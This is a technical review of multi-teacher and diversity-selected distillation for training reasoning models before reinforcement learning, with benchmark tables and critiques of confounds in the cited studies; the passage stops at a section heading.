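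The 4B student's score of 34% also looks suspiciously low. *More Than One Teacher* (Yuan, Ding and colleagues, 2025) reports 51.4% on MATH-500 for Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, an older model less than half the size, before any further training. The scores aren't directly comparable, because that paper sampled at a lower temperature and its model had already learned to follow instructions. Still, after 200 steps of reinforcement learning on mathematics, the 4B student would probably have scored higher unless something was holding it back.

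Zhang and colleagues tested the same 4B students again with a limit of 32,768 tokens. The students of twelve teachers still led in 15 of the 16 comparisons at pass@1 and pass@64, so the earlier, shorter limit didn't create the lead. It could still have inflated the lead, since one that shrank from 31 points to 3 would be counted among the 15. The paper reports scores only for the exception, pass@64 on the 2024 AIME with 16 generators, where the student of one teacher went from 13 problems solved to 16 and the student of twelve went from 15 to 14. These counts are small and come from fresh samples, but they changed in the direction the length explanation predicts.

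Average answer lengths for the two students, or the share of answers that hit the limit, would show how much of the gap comes from length. Reaching the answer in fewer tokens is a practical advantage, but it would be a benefit of shorter traces, which a developer could get from a single concise teacher.

### Could it be luck?

Each condition had only one training run. The counts of favorable comparisons make the evidence look stronger than it is, because all the comparisons within a set of puzzles share the same single-teacher run. If that run happened to go badly, every comparison would favor using several teachers.

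Zhang and colleagues repeated some runs in a related experiment. They fine-tuned a 1.7B student on 2 to 92 types of task, three times for each number, and tested it on Enigmata before any reinforcement learning. At pass@64, the three runs with two types of task ranged from 16.6% to 16.8%, and the three with 92 from 22.6% to 23.9%. Variation that small would not explain gaps of 10 to 18 points. Reinforcement learning adds more randomness, and results on the 30-problem AIME can shift by several points through sampling alone. But the gaps are in the same direction with two sizes of student and four sets of problems for reinforcement learning, so luck is unlikely to explain the overall result. The choice of teachers is a more serious concern, because repeating the same conditions wouldn't remove it.

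### Traces that several models write in turn

Two further comparisons again use a different single teacher, and their multi-teacher traces are made differently. Zhang and colleagues had several models write each trace together, rather than collecting complete traces from different teachers. One model wrote up to 1,024 tokens, the next continued from there, and so on until the trace ended.

The first of these tasks is program simulation, where the student works out the final state of a short program. The student, OLMo3-7B, trained on 10,000 traces written either by Qwen3-8B alone or by groups of up to four models taking turns. After 75 steps of reinforcement learning, its pass@64 on 500 problems was 33.0% with the jointly written traces and 8.2% with those from Qwen3-8B alone.

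This is the largest relative gain in any of the comparisons, but the comparison is also one of the least controlled. The models that took turns include Qwen3.5-27B and Qwen3.6-27B, which are newer than Qwen3-8B and more than three times its size, so the traces may simply have been better. Taking turns may also teach the student to find and fix its own mistakes, because a model that takes over a half-finished solution may have to do the same with another model's mistakes. That would be valuable, but it wouldn't show that the student had learned more routes, or that complete traces from the same models would have worked as well.

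The second task is OMEGA, this time with OMEGA problems in the fine-tuning stage. The single teacher was Qwen3-4B, and the students were three Qwen3 models of different sizes. The 4B student solved 33.3% of 300 test problems within 64 attempts with jointly written traces, and 21.7% with Qwen3-4B's traces. The gap was largest for the smallest student and only four problems for the 14B student.

Family fit would have favored the single teacher here, so the result is more evidence that family fit isn't the main cause. However, the set of models again included larger ones, such as Qwen3-14B. Reinforcement learning also capped answers at 2,048 tokens, which disadvantages a student whose teacher writes long answers. The near tie at 14B suggests that stronger students may need the extra teachers less, but a difference of four problems out of 300 is too small to show whether they still benefit.

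### Choosing a different generator for each type of task

Another comparison comes from telecommunications. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *TelecomGPT-R1*, fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on worked answers about network standards, engineering calculations and faults, then used DAPO for reinforcement learning. They compared traces from one generic generator with traces from several generators, each suited to a type of task. These are the accuracies on the two benchmarks that they considered most sensitive to the traces:

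| Traces | Calculations, before → after RL | Fault diagnosis, before → after RL |
|---|---|---|
| One generic generator | 72.0% → 65.2% | 59.0% → 72.9% |
| Generators suited to each task | 68.0% → 75.0% | 42.0% → 75.0% |

Training on the generic traces gave higher scores on both benchmarks before reinforcement learning but lower scores on both afterwards, so choosing between the two training sets by the earlier scores would have meant choosing the worse one.

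Wang, Wu and colleagues attribute this to the generic traces teaching a shallow answer format that gives reinforcement learning nothing to build on. That can't be quite right, since the same student gained 13.9 points on fault diagnosis. The number of teachers probably didn't make the difference. The calculation traces included Python code that a program ran again to check the result, and the fault traces followed a fixed set of diagnostic rules, so the two training sets differed in quality and in kind. Each problem also got its trace from the generator for that type of task, so, as with the geometry and algebra teachers in the earlier example, the training set was more varied as a whole but didn't show the student more ways to solve any one problem.

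### Bringing teachers in during reinforcement learning

The experiments described so far use the teachers' text only before reinforcement learning. Yuan and colleagues use it during reinforcement learning. Their method, Adaptive Multi-Guidance Policy Optimization (AMPO), works like GRPO as long as at least one of the student's eight attempts at a problem is correct. If all eight fail, AMPO replaces some of them, usually two, with teachers' correct solutions. The group then has mixed rewards, so the student learns from a problem it couldn't solve and from reasoning it hadn't produced itself.

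The pool holds solutions from four teachers with 7 or 8 billion parameters each. AMPO prefers those that the student seems best able to follow. If $z$ is the teacher's reasoning and $y^*$ the correct answer, the score is

$$r_p = \exp\left(\frac{1}{|y^*|}\sum_{t} \log p_\theta(y^*_t \mid z, y^*_1,\dots,y^*_{t-1})\right)$$

This is the geometric mean of the probabilities that the student gives to the tokens of the correct answer after reading the teacher's reasoning. If two solutions tie, AMPO takes the shorter one.

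With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as the student, average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks was 36.1% after ordinary GRPO and 40.4% after AMPO. Yuan and colleagues also varied the pool:

| Teachers in the pool | Attempts replaced | Choice of solution | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 only | 1 | no choice | 38.0% |
| Four with long traces | 1 | highest score | 39.4% |
| Four with long traces | 2 | highest score | 40.4% |
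| Four with long traces | 2 | random | 38.7% |
| Four with long traces, plus DeepSeek-R1 | 2 | highest score | 39.8% |
| Four with short traces | 2 | highest score | 37.8% |
| Four with long and four with short traces | 2 | highest score | 39.6% |

They interpret the first and third rows as strong evidence that several modest teachers are better than one powerful one. But those rows also differ in the number of attempts replaced. When one attempt is replaced in both cases, the four teachers' lead falls from 2.4 points to 1.4. AMPO can also choose among the four teachers' solutions. When it chooses at random, the four teachers lead DeepSeek-R1 by only 0.7 points, even with two attempts replaced instead of one. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from picking a suitable solution for each problem, not from exposing the student to a mixture.

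One result points the other way. When AMPO replaced four attempts, accuracy rose to 41.1%, the highest of all, although training became less stable. With four teachers and four replacements, AMPO has little or nothing left to choose, so the student benefits from seeing all the solutions. The result doesn't show whether they need to come from different teachers, because that would have required a comparison with four different solutions by DeepSeek-R1.

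As in the sweeps, adding teachers didn't steadily improve accuracy. Accuracy was lower when DeepSeek-R1 was added to the four long-trace teachers, and lower still when the four short-trace teachers were added instead. Again, none of the four smaller teachers was tested alone.

Yuan and colleagues also tried the usual two-stage recipe of ordinary fine-tuning on the four teachers' traces followed by GRPO. This reached 42.7%, better than AMPO alone. Replacing GRPO with AMPO in the second stage raised the score only to 43.2%, which suggests that bringing the teachers back in the second stage adds little when the first has already used several. Yuan and colleagues note that 42.7% is well above what earlier papers achieved with a single teacher in the first stage, but those papers used other data and training settings, so the comparison is weak evidence about the number of teachers.

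### Training teachers to complement each other

Picking teachers from a list of published models leaves it to chance whether they differ in useful ways. Lu, Chen and Tang (2026), in *Beyond the Best Teacher*, instead train their teachers to be different. They call the method Residual GRPO, and it works like this:

1. Train the first teacher by GRPO on all the problems.
2. Sample 16 answers from it for every problem and record its success rate on each.
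3. Remove the problems on which any teacher so far succeeds more than half the time.
4. Train the next teacher on the remaining problems, from the same starting model as the first, and repeat.

Lu and colleagues tested whether the four resulting teachers complement each other by comparing them with four others, each trained on a random quarter of the problems. They counted a test problem as solved if any of the four teachers solved it in eight attempts. On three years of the AIME, the Residual GRPO teachers solved 47.8% of the problems and the others solved 33.3%. Averaged over three families of competitions, the figures were 59.3% and 52.7%.

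This is less impressive than it looks because the two groups got different amounts of training. The first Residual GRPO teacher alone trained on as many problems as the other four put together. Four ordinary runs on the full set, differing only in random seed, would be a fairer comparison and show how much variety comes from chance.

Lu and colleagues then combine the teachers into one student. The student writes its own answers, and the loss pulls its token probabilities towards those of the teachers. The loss includes only teachers that reliably solve the problem and weights each in proportion to $\exp(s_r/0.25)$, where $s_r$ is the teacher's success rate. For example, if two teachers succeed 90% and 60% of the time, their weights are 77% and 23%. When one teacher is clearly the best on a problem, an extra term in the loss preserves the tokens that it favors much more than the others do.

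These are the average accuracies on seven mathematics competitions for models with 1.7 billion parameters:

| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Starting model | 5.40% |
| Average of the four teachers | 15.91% |
| Best teacher | 16.37% |
| Student of four, equal weights | 15.81% |
| Student of four, weighted by success | 15.99% |
| Student of two, full method | 16.10% |
| Student of four, full method | 16.70% |

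Giving the four teachers equal weight produced a student about as good as the average teacher and worse than the best one. Only the full method with four teachers beat the best teacher, by 0.33 points. That is 324 correct attempts against 319, out of almost 1,800, which on its own is no evidence of a real difference. The lead was larger for 4B models, at 21.97% against 20.55%. The 1.7B student also beat its best teacher at programming (20.83% against 19.23%) and at following instructions (28.50% against 26.67%). Its coverage didn't improve in the same way, as its pass@8 at programming was 32.9%, below the 34.3% of one of its teachers.

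The reinforcement learning in this method happens before the teachers are combined, and the student gets none afterwards. So the experiment doesn't show whether complementary teachers would give a student a better start for its own reinforcement learning. A simple test would be to fine-tune one student on traces from the four Residual GRPO teachers and another on the same number from the best one, then run GRPO on both. Since all four teachers are the same size and started from the same model, this would also mostly avoid confusing the effect of the number of teachers with the effect of which teachers were used.

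## Getting varied solutions from a single teacher

A developer can vary the solution methods in a training set while using a single teacher. The developer samples many more solutions from the teacher than the student will train on, then keeps either a varied selection or a selection of similar ones. If students trained on the two selections differ after the same reinforcement learning, a difference in teachers can't be the reason.

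### Selecting solutions that are far apart

Zhang and colleagues select solutions by fingerprint, the list of numbers that describes how a trace proceeds. Their algorithm has four steps:

1. Divide the budget evenly between domains such as mathematics, code and science.
2. Within each domain, sort the solutions into clusters with similar fingerprints.
3. Give each cluster a quota in proportion to its size, with a minimum of one solution.
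4. In each cluster, choose the solution closest to the cluster's average. Then keep adding the solution farthest from those already chosen until the quota is full.

"Farthest" here refers to the distance from the nearest solution already chosen. If $S$ is the set chosen so far from a cluster and $\phi_i$ is the fingerprint of solution $i$, the next choice is

$$\arg\max_{i\notin S}\ \min_{j\in S}\ \|\phi_i-\phi_j\|$$

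Real fingerprints contain many numbers, but six invented solutions with one number each are enough to show how the algorithm works:

| Solution | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fingerprint | 0 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 9 | 21 |

Suppose the budget is four solutions, and the clustering puts A to E in one cluster and F in another. Exact proportions would give quotas of 3.33 and 0.67, which become 3 and 1. The algorithm starts with B because it is closest to the average of A to E, which is 5.4. A comes next because it is farthest from B, at a distance of 5. C, D and E are 1, 2 and 4 away from their nearest chosen solution, which is B in each case, so the third choice is E. F fills the other cluster's quota, and the diverse set is A, B, E and F.

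For comparison, Zhang and colleagues build a set of similar solutions from those closest to the domain's average. The six numbers average 8, so the similar set is B, C, D and E. The mean distance between two solutions is 11.2 in the diverse set and 2.2 in the similar one.

Without the clusters, step 4 would favor unusual solutions at the edges of the pool. The quotas ensure that most of the selected solutions come from the regions where most of the pool lies. When Zhang and colleagues selected 100,000 solutions from published collections, they used 40,000 clusters, so the average cluster supplied only 2.5 solutions and much of the selection's spread across the pool came from the clustering.

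The algorithm also compares solutions to different problems, so a diverse set of solutions can cover a wider range of problems than a set of similar ones. This wider range might help the student even if it learned no additional ways to solve any one problem.

### One teacher and two selections

In the test with a single source, Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507 generated all the candidate solutions to prompts in mathematics, science, synthetic tasks and instruction following, and 246,022 passed the checker. From these, Zhang and colleagues selected one set of diverse solutions and one set of similar solutions at each of three sizes (10,000, 25,000 and 50,000), with at most eight solutions per prompt. They trained a separate copy of Qwen3-4B-Base on each set. After GRPO, the model trained on diverse solutions scored higher at every size, by 3.39 to 6.17 points of pass@8 averaged over ten mathematics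 competitions.

Variety can therefore help without a second teacher. The diverse set did better at all three sizes, and each size used a separate pair of training runs, so this is better evidence than leads at three values of $k$ from a single run. It is still limited, because all three pairs would favor the diverse set one time in eight by chance. The reinforcement learning was also short, at 50 steps for the smallest sets and 30 for the others.

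The size of the diverse set's lead over the similar set is a poor guide to what a developer could gain, because the similar set, made up of the 10,000 most average solutions in the pool, is an artificially narrow control. A developer who ignored routes would probably use something closer to a random sample, whose spread would fall between those of the two sets. This test had no random set, so the lead could come mostly from the diverse set helping or mostly from the similar set doing harm.

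The two sets could also contain different problems. They had the same balance between domains, but one could have harder mathematics problems or more types of them. Choosing four varied solutions to each problem for one set and four similar ones for the other, from the same eight solutions, would remove this difference.

### Larger gaps in shared pools

Zhang and colleagues found larger gaps on puzzles, where both sets came from one pool but several models had written the solutions. In one experiment on RLVE, the collection of puzzle generators, they selected two sets of 50,000 solutions to puzzles from 64 generators. They trained a copy of OLMo3-7B on each set, then gave both copies the same reinforcement learning on 384 generators. On puzzles from the 321 test generators that fine-tuning had not covered, the copy trained on the diverse set scored 16.9 points higher on pass@8, even after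 both copies had practiced on those puzzles during reinforcement learning.

The student trained on the diverse set solved almost twice as many puzzles as the other student. With eight attempts at each of 5,682 puzzles, it solved 1,133 that the other student missed and missed only 53 that the other student solved. It also solved 95.67% of the puzzles the other student solved. Together, these figures imply totals of about 2,300 and 1,220. The diverse set therefore widened the range of puzzles the student could solve. This doesn't prove that it added routes, because a student that used the same routes but made fewer mistakes would also solve more puzzles, including nearly all of those the other student solved.

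Difficulty doesn't explain the benefit either, at least for Qwen3-4B-Base. Two students were each fine-tuned on 200,000 solutions to puzzles of difficulty 1 to 5, then trained with reinforcement learning on difficulties up to 10 and tested on difficulties up to 15. The student trained on the diverse set scored higher at all fifteen levels, by 1.5 to 7.4 points of pass@1 and 3.4 to 10.4 points of coverage. The benefit therefore extended to levels 11 to 15, which were harder than any puzzles in training.

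Every Sokoban trace solves the same kind of box-pushing puzzle, so a wider range of tasks can't explain the result there. OLMo3-7B was trained on 86,792 traces, either diverse or similar, and then went through 75 steps of GRPO. Within 64 attempts, it solved 53.6% of 500 new boards after training on the diverse traces and 31.4% after training on the similar ones. The gap was smaller on 500 mathematics problems from OMEGA, at 45.4% against 39.4%.

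Both of these pools contained some traces written by a single model and others that several models took turns writing, so the diverse and similar sets may have had different mixtures of models. Of these experiments, only the single-teacher test rules this out as an explanation for the gaps between the sets, though it is smaller and its gaps are narrower. Both the single-teacher test and the puzzle experiments used the narrow control and one training run per condition.

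### Comparison with random selection

A fairer test compares the method with random selection, which requires no extra computation. Zhang and colleagues ran this test on three published collections of reasoning traces. They also tried farthest-point selection with gradients, text embeddings or word counts instead of fingerprints, and a simpler rule that used the same fingerprints. Every selector chose 100,000 traces to train OLMo3-7B, which then went through 64 steps of GRPO.

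| Collection | Selectors compared with the full method |
|---|---|
| OpenThoughts3 | random, simpler rule, gradients, embeddings, words |
| INTELLECT-3 | random, simpler rule, gradients, embeddings |
| Nemotron-Cascade 2 | random, simpler rule, gradients |

The full method had the highest mean score on every collection, at both pass@1 and pass@8. Its relative lead over the alternatives, including random selection, was between 1.2% and 10.8%. At a mean score of 50%, that would be a lead of 0.6 to 5.4 points.

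Each selector had one training run on each collection, so a small lead in any single comparison could be luck. Luck is less likely to explain why the full method finished first on all three collections, since that would happen by chance alone about once in 120 times. But the full method lost on some individual benchmarks, which the mean scores don't show.

It is less clear whether the fingerprints themselves explain the better results. The selectors based on gradients, embeddings and words all used farthest-point selection without clustering. On OpenThoughts3, using the fingerprints with this simpler rule also gave worse results than the full method, so clustering might improve the other selectors too.

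The full method also needs no GPU time, whereas selecting by embeddings took 175 to 232 GPU-hours on collections of about two million solutions, more than selecting by gradients. These figures exclude the compute needed to generate the solutions, which matters to a developer who doesn't already have a large pool. In the single-teacher test, the pool was about 5 to 25 times as large as the selected sets.

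Zhang and colleagues also compared diverse and similar sets from the three published collections. The diverse sets scored 4.9 to 18.5 points higher in average accuracy on every mathematics benchmark. These scores come from very early in reinforcement learning, after 8 steps for OpenThoughts3 and Nemotron-Cascade 2 and 16 for INTELLECT-3. Eight steps cover only 1,024 problems, so the scores may mostly reflect what the students learned in fine-tuning. The leads over random selection are probably smaller mainly because random sets are less narrow than similar ones. But those leads were also measured at the end of the 64-step run, when more reinforcement learning could have reduced the differences.

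A diverse selection is not a safe choice for every skill. The student trained on the similar set from INTELLECT-3 solved 6.00% of the Enigmata puzzles within four attempts, compared with 1.75% for the student trained on the diverse set. Both scores are very low, and both training sets consisted of mathematics, code and science, so the gap may have little to do with solution routes. On IFBench, a test of following instructions, students trained on the similar sets from INTELLECT-3 and OpenThoughts3 also scored higher, by about a point or less.

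### Several solutions to fewer problems

A budget of 300 solutions could cover 300 problems once or 100 problems three times. Ju and colleagues compared the two by fine-tuning Qwen3-4B-Base on solutions from OpenThoughts3, which has 16 solutions to each of 53,125 mathematics problems. For the option with 300 problems, they chose the problems and solutions at random. For the option with 100 problems, they used Reasoning Path Divergence, their measure of how much the steps of two solutions differ.

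Their method first looks for problems with at least one unusual solution. It calculates each solution's average distance from the other solutions to the same problem, and the highest of these averages is the problem's score. If a problem has nine identical solutions and a tenth at a distance of 0.3 from each of them, its score is 0.3, whereas the average over all pairs would be only 0.06. The method then picks three solutions for each of the 100 highest-scoring problems, each time adding the one with the highest average distance from those already chosen.

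The two students had similar pass@1 scores, but training on three solutions per problem led to higher coverage. At pass@16, the average gain across three mathematics benchmarks was 2.80 points. The largest gain, averaged over four runs of the test, was 4.99 points on the 2024 AIME, or about one and a half of its 30 problems.

Seeing more approaches per problem could produce this pattern. The students went through their 300 examples twelve times, so the student with one solution per problem had many chances to memorise a single opening for each. But the method also selected the problems, while those in the other set were chosen at random. Problems that allow several approaches may be better training material even with one solution each.

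These scores were measured before reinforcement learning, but Zhang and colleagues write that the approach kept its advantage afterward. The experiment used only 300 examples, far fewer than a typical training run, and the best balance could be different with more examples.

Adding solutions without removing problems gives the student more training text as well as more variety, so any improvement could come from either. Zhang and colleagues make this criticism of a 2023 paper by Zheng Yuan and colleagues, which added distinct correct solutions to each problem. Among studies that compare teachers or numbers of answers per problem, they also cite the papers on OpenThoughts and AceReason-Nemotron 1.1, a reasoning model trained with both fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Collecting more answers doesn't guarantee more strategies, since Ju and colleagues found only one strategy for most of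 the problems they screened.

### Rewriting a solution by fixed rules

If a teacher keeps using the same strategy, a program can produce variations of it. *Diverse Reasoning Paths Matter* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a method called EquivAug, which turns a solution into a formula, rearranges the formula and turns it back into prose. For example, suppose four children each get three apples and two pears. A solution might add 3 + 2 = 5 and multiply by 4 to get 20 pieces of fruit. The rule $a(b+c) = ab + ac$ leads to another solution, which adds 4 × 3 = 12 apples and 4 × 2 = 8 pears.

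For logic problems, the method instead rewrites the premises in equivalent forms, such as replacing "if A then B" with "if not B then not A", and gives them to an automatic theorem prover. The prover often finds a different proof when the form or order of the premises changes. A language model then explains the proof in ordinary English.

A program checks the formulas and proofs, which is a stricter test than checking the final answer. The language model writes the prose after this check, so it could still introduce a mistake. Many of the rewrites are also minor. Few people would call changing $a + b$ to $b + a$ a different method, although it produces a different sequence of calculations.

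Liu and colleagues tested the students after GRPO on GSM8K, the school-level word problems, and FOLIO, a set of logic problems. These are the accuracies for two Qwen2.5 students and Llama-3.1-8B:

| Fine-tuning data | GSM8K, 1.5B | GSM8K, 3B | GSM8K, 8B | FOLIO, 1.5B | FOLIO, 3B | FOLIO, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original solutions | 76.87% | 83.00% | 72.47% | 64.08% | 75.61% | 73.39% |
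| Paraphrases | 74.52% | 82.90% | 75.20% | 62.56% | 72.51% | 75.17% |
| EquivAug | 76.95% | 83.09% | 76.35% | 65.41% | 78.27% | 75.61% |

EquivAug scores highest in every column, but its lead over the original GSM8K solutions is only 0.08 and 0.09 points for the two Qwen students, or about one problem out of 1,319. The comparison with paraphrases is more informative because the EquivAug and paraphrase sets were about the same size, with 30,000 examples for GSM8K and 8,000 for FOLIO. EquivAug leads paraphrasing by 0.19 to 5.76 points, which is some evidence that changing the steps helps more than changing the words.

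Most of these leads are small compared with an inconsistency in the results. The 1.5B student with up to five solutions per GSM8K problem scored 76.95% after GRPO in one table and 75.06% in another, which reports a separate experiment on the number of rewrites. Its accuracy before GRPO was the same in both tables. If the two figures come from repeated runs of GRPO, chance alone can shift a score by almost two points.

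In the experiment, accuracy was highest with up to five solutions per problem. It was 74.22% with up to three, 74.38% with up to ten and 73.09% with up to twenty. These differences are too small to establish that five is the best number, but there is no sign that adding more rewrites keeps improving accuracy. Liu and colleagues also found that rewriting a solution once worked better than applying several rules in succession, perhaps because the later versions became unnatural.

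They report that methods with more varied steps before GRPO tended to have higher accuracy after it, with average rank correlations of 0.87 on GSM8K and 0.67 on FOLIO. Each correlation covers only four methods, including one in which the student sampled its own solutions. Training on FOLIO's original data was a clear exception. That data had no reasoning, so the students learned to give just the answer, and their outputs had almost no variety. Yet the 3B student trained this way finished second of the four after GRPO, three points ahead of the student trained on the paraphrases.

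### Reusing the attempts from a teacher's own training

A teacher trained with reinforcement learning has already written many solutions during its training. Developers usually discard these and have the finished teacher write new ones. In *Don't Discard Your Rollouts*, Tiwari, Strubell and Kolter (2026) kept them. One of their teachers, a 4B model, produced 239,592 attempts over 234 steps of GRPO. These attempts came from the same model at different stages of training, so they may include approaches that the finished teacher rarely uses, as well as early attempts made before it had learned some of its skills.

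Students trained on one random correct attempt per problem scored lower than students of the finished teacher, by an average of 1.95 points in mathematics and 4.44 in programming. Mixing stages might be harmful, but the comparison is uneven because the finished teacher's new solutions formed sets five to ten times as large. The mathematics sets were larger because they kept several solutions per problem, and the programming set was larger because it covered more problems.

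Tiwari and colleagues nearly closed the gap with a more selective method that required no new solutions from the teacher. They first fine-tuned the student on problems that the teacher had always solved. They then used direct preference optimization, which trains on pairs of answers to make the correct one more likely relative to the incorrect one. For each problem, they chose the correct and incorrect attempts to which the teacher had given the highest average probability per token. The students finished 0.37 points behind in mathematics, a difference that could be chance, and 0.89 points ahead in programming.

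Choosing the most probable attempts is nearly the opposite of choosing for variety, since it presumably favors the teacher's most typical solutions. It still raised accuracy on MATH-500 by about 1.5 points over a random choice in ordinary fine-tuning. This doesn't contradict the results for diverse selection, because Tiwari and colleagues measured average accuracy rather than coverage and didn't follow fine-tuning with reinforcement learning, where a wider range of solutions would be most useful.

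## When mixing teachers gives worse results than one well-chosen teacher

A developer who takes varied solutions from one teacher still has to choose that teacher, and in one experiment the choice alone changed a student's score by almost 20 points. A developer who has found the best teacher may therefore get worse results by adding others, and several studies report such losses. However, none of these studies applied reinforcement learning after mixing the teachers.

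### How much the choice of teacher matters

To choose a teacher for the OpenThoughts3 collection, Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025), in *Open Thoughts*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 31,600 traces at a time. They compared three teachers on code problems and again on mathematics problems, and scored each student on eight benchmarks:

| Problems | Teacher | Code | Mathematics | Science | All eight |
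|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | QwQ-32B | 29.5% | 58.7% | 44.6% | 44.2% |
| Code | DeepSeek-R1 | 27.2% | 54.7% | 46.5% | 42.3% |
| Code | Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 0.5% | 52.1% | 37.2% | 29.0% |
| Mathematics | QwQ-32B | 10.9% | 71.6% | 53.2% | 44.2% |
| Mathematics | DeepSeek-R1 | 14.9% | 64.8% | 46.7% | 41.6% |
| Mathematics | Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 7.1% | 49.0% | 38.2% | 30.6% |

Averaged over all eight benchmarks, QwQ-32B beat DeepSeek-R1 as a teacher by 1.9 points with traces on code problems and by 2.6 points with traces on mathematics problems. On the mathematics benchmarks alone, QwQ-32B's mathematics traces led by 6.8 points. Yet DeepSeek-R1 is the stronger model on several of the same benchmarks, including JEEBench, where it outscores QwQ-32B by 23 points, so a developer who chose the model with the higher scores would have ended up with the worse teacher.

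DeepSeek-R1's code traces did lead to better science scores, and its mathematics traces led to better code scores. A mixture of teachers might have given both advantages, but each student in this comparison had only one teacher.

Guha and colleagues tested mixtures of problem sources. They ranked sources of code problems by how well student models learned from each, then drew 31,600 problems from the best 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16. The average scores were 39.9%, 41.3%, 38.6%, 37.0% and 36.4%, respectively. Each added source ranked below those already in the set, so beyond two sources the loss of quality outweighed any benefit from variety. Adding teachers carries the same risk, although the comparison is inexact because another teacher can add a second solution to a good problem without adding a worse problem.

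Tian, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Correct Answers Are Equal*, found larger gaps between teachers. They had three models answer the same 1.89 million prompts, repeating each prompt until an answer passed an automatic check, and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on each model's answers:

| Test | AM-Thinking-v1 | Qwen3-235B-A22B | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 84.3% | 79.4% | 70.9% |
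| AIME 2025 | 72.2% | 62.2% | 52.8% |
| MATH-500 | 98.4% | 93.9% | 95.8% |
| LiveCodeBench | 65.9% | 59.6% | 57.0% |

The prompts were identical and average answer length ranged from 3,757 to 4,197 tokens, so neither the problems nor the amount of text explains these gaps. The team that ran the comparison also made AM-Thinking-v1, which is a reason for some caution.

Its traces were also the most predictable, with an average perplexity of 2.5 when measured with another 32-billion-parameter model, compared with 2.9 for DeepSeek-R1 and 3.0 for Qwen3-235B-A22B. A perplexity of 2.5 is equivalent to the uncertainty of choosing among 2.5 equally likely next tokens. Tian and colleagues interpret low perplexity as high quality, but it could also mean that the traces were closer to what the student already wrote and so easier to learn.

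The study did not train a student on a mixture of teachers' traces. Its three students, each trained on one teacher's traces, averaged 62.4% on the 2025 AIME, almost ten points below the best teacher's student. If a student trained on a mixture would otherwise score that average, variety would have to add almost ten points for it to match the best teacher's student.

### Do teachers contradict each other?

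A mixture could also do worse than its best teacher because the teachers' explanations conflict. TinyLLM, an earlier method for distilling several teachers, trains a small student on the correct answer to each question and on every teacher's rationale, a short explanation. *Exploring Knowledge Purification in Multi-Teacher Knowledge Distillation for LLMs* (2026) tested it with up to four teachers. The loss is

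$$L = L_{\text{answer}} + \sum_{j=1}^{n} \lambda_j L_j$$

where $L_j$ is the loss on teacher $j$'s rationale. The weights $\lambda_j$ were 4 for one teacher, 2 each for two, 1.33 each for three and 1 each for four, so the total weight on rationales stayed the same as their number grew. These are the average accuracies on four sets of multiple-choice questions, for students with 77, 248 and 783 million parameters:

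| Teachers | 77M | 248M | 783M |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLAN-T5 xlarge | 40.45% | 53.59% | 62.50% |
| + Llama 2-chat | 42.61% | 55.33% | 63.61% |
| + BioMistral-7B | 40.58% | 53.13% | 62.51% |
| + Llama-3.1-8B | 41.45% | 52.76% | 62.53% |

All three students did best with two teachers. The paper attributes the decline beyond two to conflict between teachers, but it doesn't measure conflict separately from accuracy. Teachers were also added in a fixed order, so the effect of how many there were can't be separated from the effect of which ones they were. The sweeps by Zhang and colleagues have the same problem. A weak third teacher doesn't fully explain the decline either. Adding Llama 2-chat helped and adding BioMistral-7B hurt, though their average accuracy is almost the same (49% and 50%). With four teachers, only the 248M student scored lower than it had with one.

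The paper's remedy, knowledge purification, reduces the four rationales for each question to one. When GPT-4 merged them into a single explanation, the 783M student scored 63.32%, barely more than the 62.53% it reached with all four. A small program that picked one teacher for each question raised the score to 67.20%.

That program learned from examples of which teachers answered which questions correctly, so much of the gain may come from avoiding explanations by teachers who were wrong. The answer checker already reduces this problem in pipelines for reasoning models. Wrong explanations may also matter less with long traces, where Guha and colleagues found no clear benefit from filtering answers. The chosen rationales still come from several teachers, but the student sees only one solution to each question and so loses the variety most useful for exploring alternatives on the same problem.

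### Traces that are too hard for a small student

Some teachers are a poor choice because the student is too small to learn from them. Li, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, call this the small-model learnability gap. They fine-tuned ten students on solutions to 7,500 problems from MATH, a collection of competition problems. One comparison used long traces from QwQ-32B-Preview and short ones from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. Another used solutions from a large teacher, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, and a small one, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. These are the average scores of the Qwen2.5 students on five mathematics benchmarks:

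| Student | Long traces | Short traces | Large teacher | Small teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 14.8% | 19.5% | 16.9% | 20.4% |
| 1.5B | 27.0% | 34.2% | 32.2% | 33.0% |
| 3B | 40.3% | 43.4% | 39.7% | 39.4% |
| 7B | 48.9% | 47.2% | 48.9% | 42.3% |
| 14B | 59.2% | 54.3% | 52.9% | 49.9% |
| 32B | 73.0% | 59.3% | 59.5% | 53.0% |

Students with up to 3 billion parameters learned more from short traces, while larger students learned more from long ones. The crossover came at about the same size for the Llama students. Li and colleagues suspect that small models lack the mathematical knowledge to follow the harder traces. They base this partly on the fact that trace length made less difference for a 1.5B student that already specialised in mathematics.

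Small students may also learn to write answers as long as a teacher's without learning to finish them. In *Open-MOPD*, Gao, Chi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 93,000 mathematics traces. After this training, 69–80% of the model's answers hit a limit of about 31,000 tokens, and its best score on the 2024 AIME was 7.08%. Qwen2.5-7B-Base, trained on the same traces, reached 31.25%, and only 13% of its answers hit the limit.

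Mixing helped here. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct scored 45.9% when a fifth of its traces were long and the rest short, compared with 40.3% with only long traces and 43.4% with only short ones. Mixing the large and small teachers' solutions in the same proportions gave 45.8%, compared with 39.7% and 39.4% when each teacher was used alone. Llama-3.2-3B also did better with both kinds of mixture.

The size of these gains is uncertain. The students gave one answer per problem, and the average gives the 30-problem AIME test the same weight as far larger tests. Two of the six points by which the second mixture beat the large teacher come from three AIME problems. The proportions were also the best of several that Li and colleagues tried. Still, a teacher that is too hard to learn from alone may be useful in small amounts.

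### One teacher, four teachers and merged students

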